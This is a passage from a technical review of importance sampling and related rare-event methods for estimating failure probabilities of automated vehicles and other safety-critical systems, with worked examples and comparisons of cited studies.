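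Premature collapse is harder to notice, because the thresholds keep rising while the proposal becomes too narrow. In the earlier driving example, nine-tenths of the policy's failures are dry cut-ins and one-tenth are wet ones. If a stage has 20 elite runs drawn in these proportions, there is a 12 percent chance that none is wet. The refit then gives wet cut-ins probability zero, no later stage can draw one, and the final estimate is on average a tenth too low. De Boer and colleagues recommend smoothing partly because a probability that reaches 0 or 1 tends to stay there. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) found in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* that the improved cross-entropy method can overfit in this way when estimating network failures, and they counteract it by adding a prior distribution to the fit.

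The fitted variance can collapse even with unlimited draws. If the variance in the normal example is fitted along with the mean, the best fit has mean 4.23 and standard deviation 0.22, because most failures lie just above 4. An estimate from 1,000 such draws will usually be within a few percent of p, but the estimator's variance is infinite because the weights grow too fast for inputs far above 4. This happens whenever the fitted variance in some direction is less than half the nominal one and the failure region extends indefinitely in that direction. Fixing the variance at its nominal value, as in the earlier calculation, prevents the problem. To detect collapse, a tester can look for fitted variances that shrink at every stage and fitted probabilities close to 0 or 1.

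Too few elite runs make the fitted parameters erratic. Kroese and colleagues estimated the probability that at least 48 of 80 independent yes-or-no inputs are positive, when each is positive with probability 0.1. They used 10,000 draws per stage and ρ = 1 percent, which left about 100 elite draws to fit 80 parameters. The best value for each parameter is 0.6, but the fitted values scattered widely around it. A typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with a reported relative error of 30 percent. The true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, more than five reported standard errors higher. The scatter was a warning in this example because the inputs are interchangeable, so their fitted values should have been similar. In other problems, a tester can repeat the fitting stages with new random numbers and compare the parameters, or compute the effective sample size of the elite weights.

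Kroese and colleagues say that more draws per stage would have helped considerably. They also tried starting from a known failure and changing one input at a time while keeping the case a failure. The resulting cases approximate draws from the zero-variance proposal, so the tester can fit a proposal to them in one step without weights. With 10,000 total draws instead of 50,000, the fitted proposal gave an estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 1 percent. *Improved cross-entropy method for estimation* (Chan and Kroese, 2012) presents a variation whose performance does not deteriorate as the number of inputs grows. Despite its name, it is not the smoothed method of 2019. Fitting from known failures requires a score that the tester can evaluate directly and quickly, which a formula provides but a slow driving simulator does not.

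## Testing automated vehicles with statistics from real driving

In 2016 Zhao and colleagues built a nominal distribution from recordings of a single driving manoeuvre, in which one car changes lanes in front of another. They then used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often an automated vehicle would hit the car cutting in. They called the approach accelerated evaluation and reported that it was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than test driving. Two years later, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system in simulated traffic and gained a factor of only 2 to 20 over plain Monte Carlo. Much of the difference arises because the first group measured its gain against test driving and the second against plain Monte Carlo.

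### Lane changes recorded in Ann Arbor

The recordings came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme that logged everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. Ninety-eight of its cars carried a camera system that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and the position of the lane markings. Zhao and colleagues found 403,581 cases of another vehicle changing lanes in front of one of these cars, and modelled only the roughly 173,600 in which the gap was shrinking.

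They described each lane change by the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), all measured when the other vehicle crossed the line. Small gaps and short times are dangerous, so they worked with the inverses of both, which puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail. After comparing 17 types of distribution, they fitted a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution to the inverse gap. For the inverse time to collision, they used an exponential distribution whose mean falls as speed rises. They drew the speed from the recorded values.

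These three numbers determine the start of a simulated run. For example, if the gap is 20 metres and the time to collision is 4 seconds, the closing speed is 5 metres per second. So if the car cutting in is travelling at 25 metres per second, the automated vehicle behind it must be travelling at 30.

The automated vehicle was a set of formulas with no learned parts. Cruise control kept it two seconds behind the car ahead, and emergency braking took over when the time to collision fell below a limit that depended on speed. Zhao and colleagues based the braking on a 2011 Volvo V60 but warned that their model might not represent the production system well.

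They estimated the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict occurred when the vehicle entered a zone reaching 30 feet behind the other car's rear bumper, and a crash occurred when the gap closed completely. To estimate the injury rate, they multiplied each crash's weight by the probability of a moderate or worse injury at that impact speed.

The cross-entropy method found different proposals for conflicts and crashes. For conflicts, it raised the average inverse gap by about 0.12 per metre, so that typical gaps were 8 metres or less, and left the time to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it changed the time to collision and left the gap almost unchanged. The definition of a conflict depends directly on the gap, whereas the emergency braking responds to the time to collision.

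The proposal distribution for the inverse gap was exponential, with a lighter tail than the Pareto distribution it replaced. It therefore undersampled the smallest gaps, which carry large weights. Plain simulations converged to similar rates, so the undersampling apparently did little harm to the estimates.

### What the acceleration counts

Zhao and colleagues ran each simulation until the 80 percent confidence interval extended no more than 20 percent on either side of the estimate, then compared distances.

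| | Conflicts | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of ordinary driving | 45,300 | 47.1 million | 47.0 million |
| Miles simulated with importance sampling | 16.4 | 4,020 | 2,530 |
| Ratio | 2,770 | 11,700 | 18,600 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles in the first row rather than driving them. For conflicts, plain Monte Carlo needed about 5,900 simulated lane changes, and they multiplied this by 7.64 miles, the average distance the instrumented cars had driven per closing lane change. Importance sampling needed 364 lane changes, and for these they counted only the distance driven during the manoeuvre, about 72 metres each.

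The ratio of 2,770 is therefore roughly 16 times 170. The factor of 16 comes from importance sampling, and the factor of 170 comes from skipping the uneventful driving between lane changes, which plain Monte Carlo in the same simulator also does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both contributed.

The reduction was larger for crashes than for conflicts because crashes are rarer. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 41 events to reach this precision, whatever their rate. Its 47.1 million miles contained 6.2 million closing lane changes, so the modelled vehicle crashed about once in 150,000 closing lane changes, or once in 1.15 million miles. If the crash runs were as long as the conflict runs, the 4,020 miles simulated with importance sampling contained about 89,000 runs, fewer than plain Monte Carlo needed by a factor of about 70.

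### A complete driving system in learned traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. To model the five that surrounded the vehicle under test, they used imitation learning to train neural networks on videos of highway driving. One network produced driving behaviour while a second was trained to distinguish it from the recordings. They trained several such models and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 parameters in the last layer. For each run, they drew a new set of parameters from this distribution, which slightly changed the style of driving. By their count, these parameters and the starting positions, headings and speeds made up about 500 random inputs.

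They tested two driving policies, one that relied mainly on laser range measurements and one that steered from rendered camera images. Under the proposal distribution, other cars boxed in the vehicle under test, and the cars behind it drove about 20 percent faster. This distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as the nominal one. For the laser-based policy, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

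These factors leave out the runs used to fit the proposal. For the laser-based policy, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 stages of 5,000 runs for fitting, then 100,000 runs for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, where p was about 10⁻⁵, the standard error was 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have given about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. But they used this policy to tune their settings, which also worked for the camera-based policy, where fitting took only 20 stages of 1,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs for the estimate, the standard error at the strictest threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for 70,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. For this policy, importance sampling was about 2.5 times as efficient, even with the fitting runs included.

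The gain was much smaller than in the lane-change study, but crashes were about as rare in both, so rarity does not explain the difference. Within each study, rarity does affect the gain. At the least strict threshold for the laser-based policy, where p was nearly 0.002, importance sampling was no more precise than the same number of plain runs.

The number of inputs matters more. Zhao and colleagues altered two inputs, and a failure depended strongly on one of them. With hundreds of inputs, the weight is a product of hundreds of ratios and can become numerically unstable. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore limited the proposal to moving each network parameter's mean by at most 0.01. This limit also kept the simulated drivers realistic, but a proposal this close to the nominal distribution cannot make failures vastly more common.

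O'Kelly and colleagues claimed a speed-up over real driving of 10 to 300 times per processor, because their simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time. With 100 processors, the speed-up becomes 1,000 to 30,000 times, about the same as that claimed for lane changes.

### The OpenPilot test

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), two of whom had worked on the highway study, next tested OpenPilot in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. OpenPilot is a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had by then driven more than 10 million miles. The researchers ran it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with five other vehicles and varying weather. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

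They replaced the cross-entropy method with adaptive multilevel splitting, which also approaches failure through a series of thresholds. It does not fit a distribution at each stage, and it avoids importance weights, which can become unstable. The algorithm discards the safest runs, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and randomly modifies the copies in a way that preserves the nominal distribution beyond the current threshold. If each stage keeps 90 percent of the runs, p is roughly 0.9 raised to the number of stages.

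Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to 10, though plain Monte Carlo did better for events more common than about one in a thousand. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found. Using the network as a proposal reduced the variance about a hundredfold for dangerous events. They gave plain Monte Carlo as many runs as splitting and the final sampling combined. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in 2018, although it leaves out the computation used to train the network.

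OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles. At that rate, 10 million miles of driving would include about 8,000 failures. This figure does not predict what customers experienced, because the simulated car had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and nobody was watching the road. Norden and colleagues noted that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes.

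The failures fell into four groups, defined by sun or rain and by low or high relative speed. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would have missed this fault.

### Altering a few manoeuvres

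Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan found a way to keep the number of altered inputs small even in busy traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, they simulated a highway on which every surrounding vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres each second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. They took the nominal probabilities from the Ann Arbor programme and a second set of recordings.

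Every second, the algorithm computes a criticality for each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle, which is the manoeuvre's nominal probability multiplied by the predicted probability that it would lead to a crash. The prediction uses standard models of human driving in place of the automated vehicle's software, which the tester need not know. If any vehicle has a criticality above zero, the algorithm selects the vehicle whose manoeuvres have the highest total criticality. It draws that vehicle's manoeuvre from a defensive mixture, a proposal that includes a fixed share ε of the nominal distribution. It draws the other vehicles' manoeuvres from the nominal distribution, so their densities cancel from the importance weight.

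Suppose ε is 0.5 and a car's only threatening manoeuvre is to cut in, which has a nominal probability of 0.001 during the next second. The mixture raises that probability to 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005. The weight of the run is multiplied by 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002, if the car cuts in, and by 2 if it does anything else. Only about 1.5 percent of manoeuvres needed altering, and a 400-metre test contained one or two of them on average, so the weight of a run was usually a product of few factors.

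Feng and colleagues tested two simulated automated vehicles, one built from driving formulas and one trained by reinforcement learning. For the first, the method cut the number of 400-metre tests from 43.9 million to 87,400, a factor of about 500. For the second, it cut the number from 141 million to 23,200, a factor of about 6,000. Each factor compares numbers of tests in the same simulator, so it measures the effect of importance sampling more directly than the ratio of miles in the lane-change study. The factor of 6,000 is rough, however, because when they repeated the test ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number needed was between 2,270 and 9,400.

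In 2021 the researchers had specified by hand how likely each dangerous manoeuvre should be. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose these probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because so little in normal traffic bears on a crash that noise hides the useful signal. Their dense version deletes the uncritical moments from the training data, which made up 99.3 percent of time steps in one experiment, and joins up those that remain. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

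For probability estimation, the network's reward has to favour precise estimates over frequent crashes. Each training run that ends in a crash earns

−(f(x)/g(x)) · (f(x)/b(x)),

where g is the proposal the network is learning and b is a fixed proposal that generates the training runs. Runs without a crash earn zero. Averaged over b, the factor 1/b cancels, which leaves minus the sum of f²/g over all crashes. That sum is the second moment of the estimate, so a higher reward means a lower variance. When the network generated its own training runs instead, the resulting proposal underestimated the crash rate.

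For a 400-metre test on a two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the share of tests that ended in a crash from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³, a factor of 20,000. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100, from 190 million to 91,000, because the crashes had unequal weights. The hand-specified method had needed about as many tests in 2021 for a similar vehicle, but training had the advantage of extending to longer and more complicated routes. Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments, some of which used a real car on a test track surrounded by virtual traffic.

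### Later tests of urban driving

By 2025, members of the Michigan group had turned the altered traffic into a test that an outside body could run on a vehicle without seeing its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presented the first results, and a two-part version under the same title followed in October 2026 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Part I describes the method, and Part II applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

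The simulated route runs through intersections, roundabouts and a main road at Mcity, the university's test track. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed faults in the software. For example, at one small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around an encroaching vehicle and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

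The result is a weak test of importance sampling because the system crashes once in 330 miles, often enough for plain simulation to reach a relative error of 10 percent in about 33,000 miles. The crash rate also excludes crashes caused by failing to detect an object, because Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all surrounding objects. They say that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

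The more important advance is in the traffic model. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a model fitted to them can get the crash rate badly wrong. Liu and colleagues add driver errors to the simulation. At each time step, a driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They compare the simulated crashes with police records and rescale the probability of each type of error until the mix of crash types matches, changing it by a factor between 0.5 and 2 per round. In each round, they assume that crashes are proportional to errors, which they say holds only for small changes.

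After this adjustment, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. This agreement is less impressive because the adjustment used crash statistics. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also draws on crash records, and argues that a reliable evaluation needs both realistic behaviour and a realistic overall mix of scenes.

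### How an error in the traffic model reaches the estimate

Importance sampling corrects for the proposal but not for a mistake in the nominal distribution. Let f be the true density of traffic and f̂ the one the tester has fitted. The average of the estimate is

Σ g(x) · [f̂(x)/g(x)] · 1(x ∈ A) = Σ f̂(x) · 1(x ∈ A).

The proposal g cancels, leaving f̂. The ratio of this result to the true p is the average of f̂(x)/f(x) over failures as they occur in real driving, so a model that describes ordinary traffic well can still give a badly wrong estimate of p.

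The lane-change study shows how easily this could happen. Exponential and Pareto distributions fitted the inverse time to collision almost equally well, differing by 0.23 percent on a standard measure of fit, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential for simplicity. Suppose a tester does the same, but the true distribution is a Pareto with the same mean and a slightly heavier tail. The probability of exceeding x times the mean is e⁻ˣ under the exponential and (1 + x/19)⁻²⁰ under the Pareto.

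| Inverse time to collision exceeds | Exponential (fitted) | Pareto (true) | True ÷ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| its mean | 36.8% | 35.8% | 0.97 |
| 3 times its mean | 4.98% | 5.33% | 1.07 |
| 5 times its mean | 0.67% | 0.94% | 1.4 |
| 12 times its mean | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 |

The two curves never differ by more than 1.2 percentage points. But if the car crashes whenever the value exceeds 12 times its mean, the true crash rate is nine times the fitted one.

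More simulation only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate. With an exponential proposal whose mean is 13 times the nominal mean, 1,600 runs give a relative error of 10 percent and a typical 95 percent confidence interval of 4.9 to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. With 160,000 runs, the interval narrows to 6.0 to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶. Both intervals are far below the true value of 56 × 10⁻⁶.

More recordings can help the tester choose between the exponential and the Pareto. Among 173,600 lane changes, the tester should see about one beyond 12 times the mean if the exponential is right and about ten if the Pareto is. Among 1,000, there would probably be none either way. The tester can also recompute the weights for the same simulated runs with the Pareto density to see how much the answer depends on the choice of density.

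Matching crash records, as Liu and colleagues do, removes only some of this error. Human drivers crash when one makes a mistake and the other fails to avoid it. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile could mean 3 × 10⁻⁴ mistakes per mile, of which the other driver fails to avoid 1 percent, or 6 × 10⁻⁴ mistakes per mile, of which the other driver fails to avoid 0.5 percent. A model based on either pair of numbers reproduces the records, but an automated vehicle that fails to avoid 10 percent of mistakes would crash 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per mile in the first model and 6 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. Comparing the vehicle with human drivers in the same simulation does not cancel the error, because its crash rate is 10 times theirs in the first model and 20 times theirs in the second.

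*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the scenario space that is dangerous, without using scenario probabilities. It includes a theorem that volume and crash rate give approximately equivalent results when comparing highly automated vehicles. This equivalence cannot hold for every pair of systems, since controller B in the earlier example failed in ten times the volume that controller A did, but 10,000 times less often in normal use.

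## Proposals learned by neural networks

Most of the proposals in these driving tests came from simple families, such as an exponential distribution for the gap between two cars. For OpenPilot, Norden and colleagues used a neural network trained on failures. A network can approximate distributions that no simple family contains, but to serve as a proposal it must generate cases quickly and have a density that the tester can compute for every case drawn. Dietrich and colleagues made the density computable by sampling uniformly inside a simple shape.

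### Failure regions that a normal distribution cannot follow

*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a test problem with two standard normal inputs. The system fails when the inputs fall inside either of two circles of radius 1, centred on (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8), and the failure probability p is 4.74 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of this probability lies in a thin, curved strip along the edge of each circle nearest the origin, because the nominal density falls so quickly with distance from the origin.

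Two normal distributions do better than a single wide one, as in the earlier example with two failure modes, but their elliptical shapes still fit a bent strip poorly. Helal and Elvira (2026) note in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* that a mixture of normal distributions may need many components to approximate such shapes. Each component adds a mean and a covariance to estimate from the same few severe runs.

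### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow draws z from a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, and passes it through an invertible function T to get the test case x = T(z). A neural network supplies the parameters of T. For a single input, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

g(x) = b(z) / |T′(z)|,

where b is the density of z and T′ is the slope of T. A steep slope spreads the draws out, so the density falls.

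In the earlier example, the system fails when a standard normal input is above 4 or below −4. Let T(z) be 40z for z between −0.1 and 0.1, z + 3.9 above that range and z − 3.9 below it. A draw of z = 0.5 becomes x = 4.4, where the slope is 1, so g(4.4) = b(0.5) = 0.352. The nominal density at 4.4 is 2.49 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the weight 7.1 × 10⁻⁵. A draw of z = 0.05 becomes x = 2, where the slope is 40, so g(2) is only about 0.01. T spreads the draws between −0.1 and 0.1 over the whole safe range, and the other 92 percent of draws fail. This proposal needs about 180 runs for a relative error of 10 percent, compared with 450 for the mixture of two normal distributions and 1,750 for the single wide one.

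With many inputs, the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives of T, replaces the slope. It measures how much T expands volume around a point. A flow stacks several layers, and their contributions add up:

ln g(x) = ln b(z) − Σ ln |det J|, summed over the layers.

Determinants of large matrices are expensive, so designers choose layers that make them easy. A coupling layer leaves half of the inputs, z₁, unchanged and transforms the other half:

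x₂ = z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁).

s and t can be neural networks of any complexity, because the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. With s = 0 and t(z₁) = z₁²/4, one layer bends a round normal distribution into a crescent.

### Training on increasingly severe failures

An untrained flow produces almost no failures, which is the same problem the cross-entropy method has at the start. *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* (Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese, 2023) proposes using a flow to simulate the rare event itself. Gao and colleagues object that almost none of the flow's draws would land in the failure region during training.

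They use a series of thresholds instead, each making the event about ten times rarer. At every stage they freeze the trained layers and add new ones. The new layers start close to the identity function, so the first draws resemble those of the previous stage and enough of them pass the next threshold. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the opposite order from the cross-entropy method, averaging over the flow's own draws. This avoids the need for importance weights during training, but it barely penalises a flow that misses a failure mode.

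For the two circles, training took 4 stages of 20 rounds with 400 draws each, or 32,000 simulator calls. The final estimate took 20 more. Gao and colleagues also tested electronic circuits whose components vary in manufacture. For an amplifier that fails with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the method used 45,000 calls, including training, and the logarithm of its estimate was off by 0.07 on average. Subset simulation was off by 0.08 with the same number of calls. Plain Monte Carlo was off by 5.4 with 100,000 calls, but this figure is not very informative. More than a quarter of runs of that size contain no failures, so their estimate is zero and its logarithm is not finite. In the test with the most inputs, 62, subset simulation did slightly better than the flow.

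For memory chips, learned proposals bring a similarly modest gain over good older methods. *OpenYield* (2025), a benchmark suite for memory circuits, attributes a hundredfold speed-up to simply shifting the sampling distribution to the nearest failure when one failure mode dominates. Liu (2023), in *Seeking the Yield Barrier*, used a flow as the proposal and reported up to 3.5 times the efficiency of the best earlier methods.

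Gao and colleagues minimise a loss that contains the severity score of every generated case, so training by backpropagation requires the score's derivatives. Helal and Elvira avoid this requirement by drawing and scoring cases before fitting the flow to the weighted results. They pass a mixture of normal distributions through one shared flow, which learns the overall curvature while the components fit separate failure regions. A repulsion term in the loss favours components that differ from the mixture as a whole.

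Early in training, 30 to 50 percent of the cases come from a broad, heavy-tailed distribution, and this share later falls to between 5 and 15 percent. The final estimate uses the learned mixture alone, so the broad distribution no longer limits the importance weights. With the recommended 100 cases per round and at least 1,000 rounds, training takes at least 100,000 simulator calls.

### Neural bridge sampling

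Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used the flow to assist an estimate made in stages. At stage k, their method multiplies the nominal density of each safe case by exp(−βₖd), where d is the distance between the case's score and the failure threshold. The resulting distribution is the nominal one when β = 0 and approaches the zero-variance proposal as β grows. Let Zₖ be the integral of the resulting density over all cases, before normalization. Then p is the product of the ratios Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, multiplied by a correction for the safe cases that remain at the last stage. None of the ratios is small, so each is easy to estimate.

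Each stage starts with 1,000 cases. The algorithm copies the more dangerous ones, then moves every case eight times, using the gradient of the score to find failures while preserving the stage's distribution. It then trains a flow to map the stage's cases to a standard normal distribution. In these coordinates, winding failure regions are easier to move through. Neighbouring stages also overlap more, which makes the estimated ratios more accurate.

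With N cases per stage, K stages and T moves, a run takes N(1 + KT) + 2KN simulator calls. For K = 11 that is 89,000 + 22,000 = 111,000. Training the flow reuses cases already simulated, so it adds no calls. Sinha and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of calls and ran ten trials. The table converts their mean squared errors to relative errors. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of plain Monte Carlo's error, so the plain Monte Carlo column uses 1/√(np) instead.

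| System | Failure probability | Simulator calls | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 111,000 | 158% | 13% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 101,000 | 79% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 71,000 | 24% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 66% | 101% | 48% |
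| Racing policy 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 101,000 | 102% | 90% | 35% |

Plain Monte Carlo needs from about 2 times as many runs as the new method for the first racing policy to about 500 times as many for the test function. On the mountain car, the method without the flow had an error of 62 percent, and adding the flow halved the error for the same number of simulator calls. For failures more common than about one in a thousand, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it ignores the extra computation a simulator call needs to return a gradient. The racing game could not supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues approximated them with a statistical model fitted to earlier runs.

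The mountain car is a small control problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified its neural controller for starts from rest, but a slight random starting speed was enough to produce the failures in the table. The two racing policies had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the first failed more than twice as often.

### Choosing each disturbance from the current state

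A flow over a whole simulated run has to model every disturbance at once. A state-dependent proposal only has to choose the next one, given the current state of the simulation. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If disturbance x leads from s to s′, the ideal choice is

g(x | s) = f(x | s) · v(s′)/v(s).

Suppose a car has a 0.001 chance of crashing from its current state. The driver ahead brakes hard with probability 0.01, which would raise the chance of a crash to 0.05. The ideal proposal makes the driver brake hard with probability 0.01 × 0.05/0.001 = 0.5. If v(s) is the probability of failure from state s, each step from s to s′ multiplies the weight by v(s)/v(s′), so the intermediate values cancel. Every run ends in failure, where v is 1, so its final weight is v at the start, which is p. This is the zero-variance proposal, and it requires v, which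 is unknown, like p.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates v during the simulation and adjusts the proposal after every step. In a small grid world where an agent failed about four times in 1,000, its estimate of the failure rate settled after 552 runs, including training, compared with 19,306 for plain Monte Carlo. Its runs were longer, so the number of simulated time steps fell ninefold while the number of runs fell 35-fold. The grid was small enough to store v in a table. For continuous problems, the method uses a statistical model for v and a flow for the proposal. The dense reinforcement learning used on highway traffic also trains a network to choose each disturbance based on the current state.

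Delecki and colleagues do not use v. Two small networks take the current state and return the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. The algorithm keeps a set of runs and generates a candidate replacement for each. It accepts the candidate with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ is the candidate's weight and w is the existing run's weight. Weights are scaled down smoothly for runs that fall short of failure. The set gradually comes to resemble failures as they occur in normal use, and the networks learn to reproduce the disturbances in it.

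They compared this with plain Monte Carlo, a cross-entropy method that does not use the state, and an earlier proposal trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average size of the error, relative to p, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Random inputs per run | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
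| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The 50,000 runs include those used for training, because every run is used in the final estimate. The reference values came from ten million plain runs and are uncertain by 4 to 7 percent, so this comparison cannot detect errors much smaller than the smallest in the table. In the pendulum and crosswalk tests, only the proposals were learned. Rules controlled the pendulum, and a standard driving formula controlled the car.

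On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction and missed one of the two ways to fall, so its estimates were about half the true value. The state-dependent proposal covers both ways with a single normal distribution per state, because it pushes left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right.

A learned proposal can be guided by a score that is not an accurate probability. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) selects robot test scenarios using a learned risk score that only ranks them. The importance weights are still correct if the tester records the probability of selecting each scenario.

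### Counting the cost of training

Whether a learned proposal is worthwhile depends on how many simulator calls its training takes. Suppose training takes 100,000 calls and yields a proposal with a relative error of 2 per draw, so 400 further draws bring the error down to 10 percent. For a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁵, plain Monte Carlo needs ten million runs to reach the same error. That is 25,000 times as many runs as the learned proposal needs if training is ignored, but only about 100 times as many if training is counted. For p = 10⁻³, plain Monte Carlo needs only 100,000 runs, as many as the training alone. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend their flow only for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ or less.

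Training accounts for a smaller share of the work when the tester wants more precision. At a relative error of 1 percent, the same proposal needs 40,000 draws after training, while plain Monte Carlo needs a billion. Including training, the speed-up is about 7,000-fold. A tester can also reuse the proposal after a software update. The importance weights remain correct because neither density depends on the software under test, but the failures may have moved to regions that the old proposal rarely samples.

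### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses a neural network to remove it in many small steps until a realistic sample remains. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trained one on simulated failures in problems with up to 1,200 inputs, and its samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of the comparison methods. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generated sensor errors for a car at an intersection, and up to 21 percent of them caused a crash. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method missed two groups of failures that were prominent in the true distribution.

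Estimating p from such samples requires their density, which is hard to compute because each step adds fresh noise. Countless paths therefore lead to the same final sample, and its density is the total over all of them. Researchers instead judge these models by comparing their samples with failures from plain Monte Carlo, which is possible only for systems that fail often enough for plain Monte Carlo to find failures. The training data can also be unbalanced. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), crashes with cars from the north were so much more frequent that a single model missed the others, so the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario.

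*Bridge Matching Sampler* (2026) describes two ways to obtain weights. The first replaces the random steps with a deterministic path that ideally gives the same distribution of samples. The change-of-variables formula then applies, but the tester has to track the change in volume at every step. The second weights the whole path instead of the final sample. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, take the second route. They leave the trained model as it is and push each step slightly towards the rare event. Each step draws from a normal distribution, so the push is a mean shift like those used for design points. If it moves the mean by θ standard deviations and the step's random noise is ε, the weight gains a factor of

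exp(−θ·ε − |θ|²/2).

These factors need no extra calls to the network. When a few paths hold most of the weight, the method copies the high-weight paths and drops the low-weight ones. The estimate is unbiased however poor the steering is, but poor steering increases its variance.

Subedi and colleagues applied this to a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulator, and estimated the probability of an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. Using 1,024 samples per estimate, they matched plain sampling with a ninth of the computation for a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻³ and 1/1,413 of the computation for 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. By their figures, a steered sample takes seven or eight times as much computation as a plain one. The speed-ups account for this, but not for the pilot runs used to choose the settings. In a simpler test, the deterministic route took 3.5 times as many network evaluations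 and was less precise.

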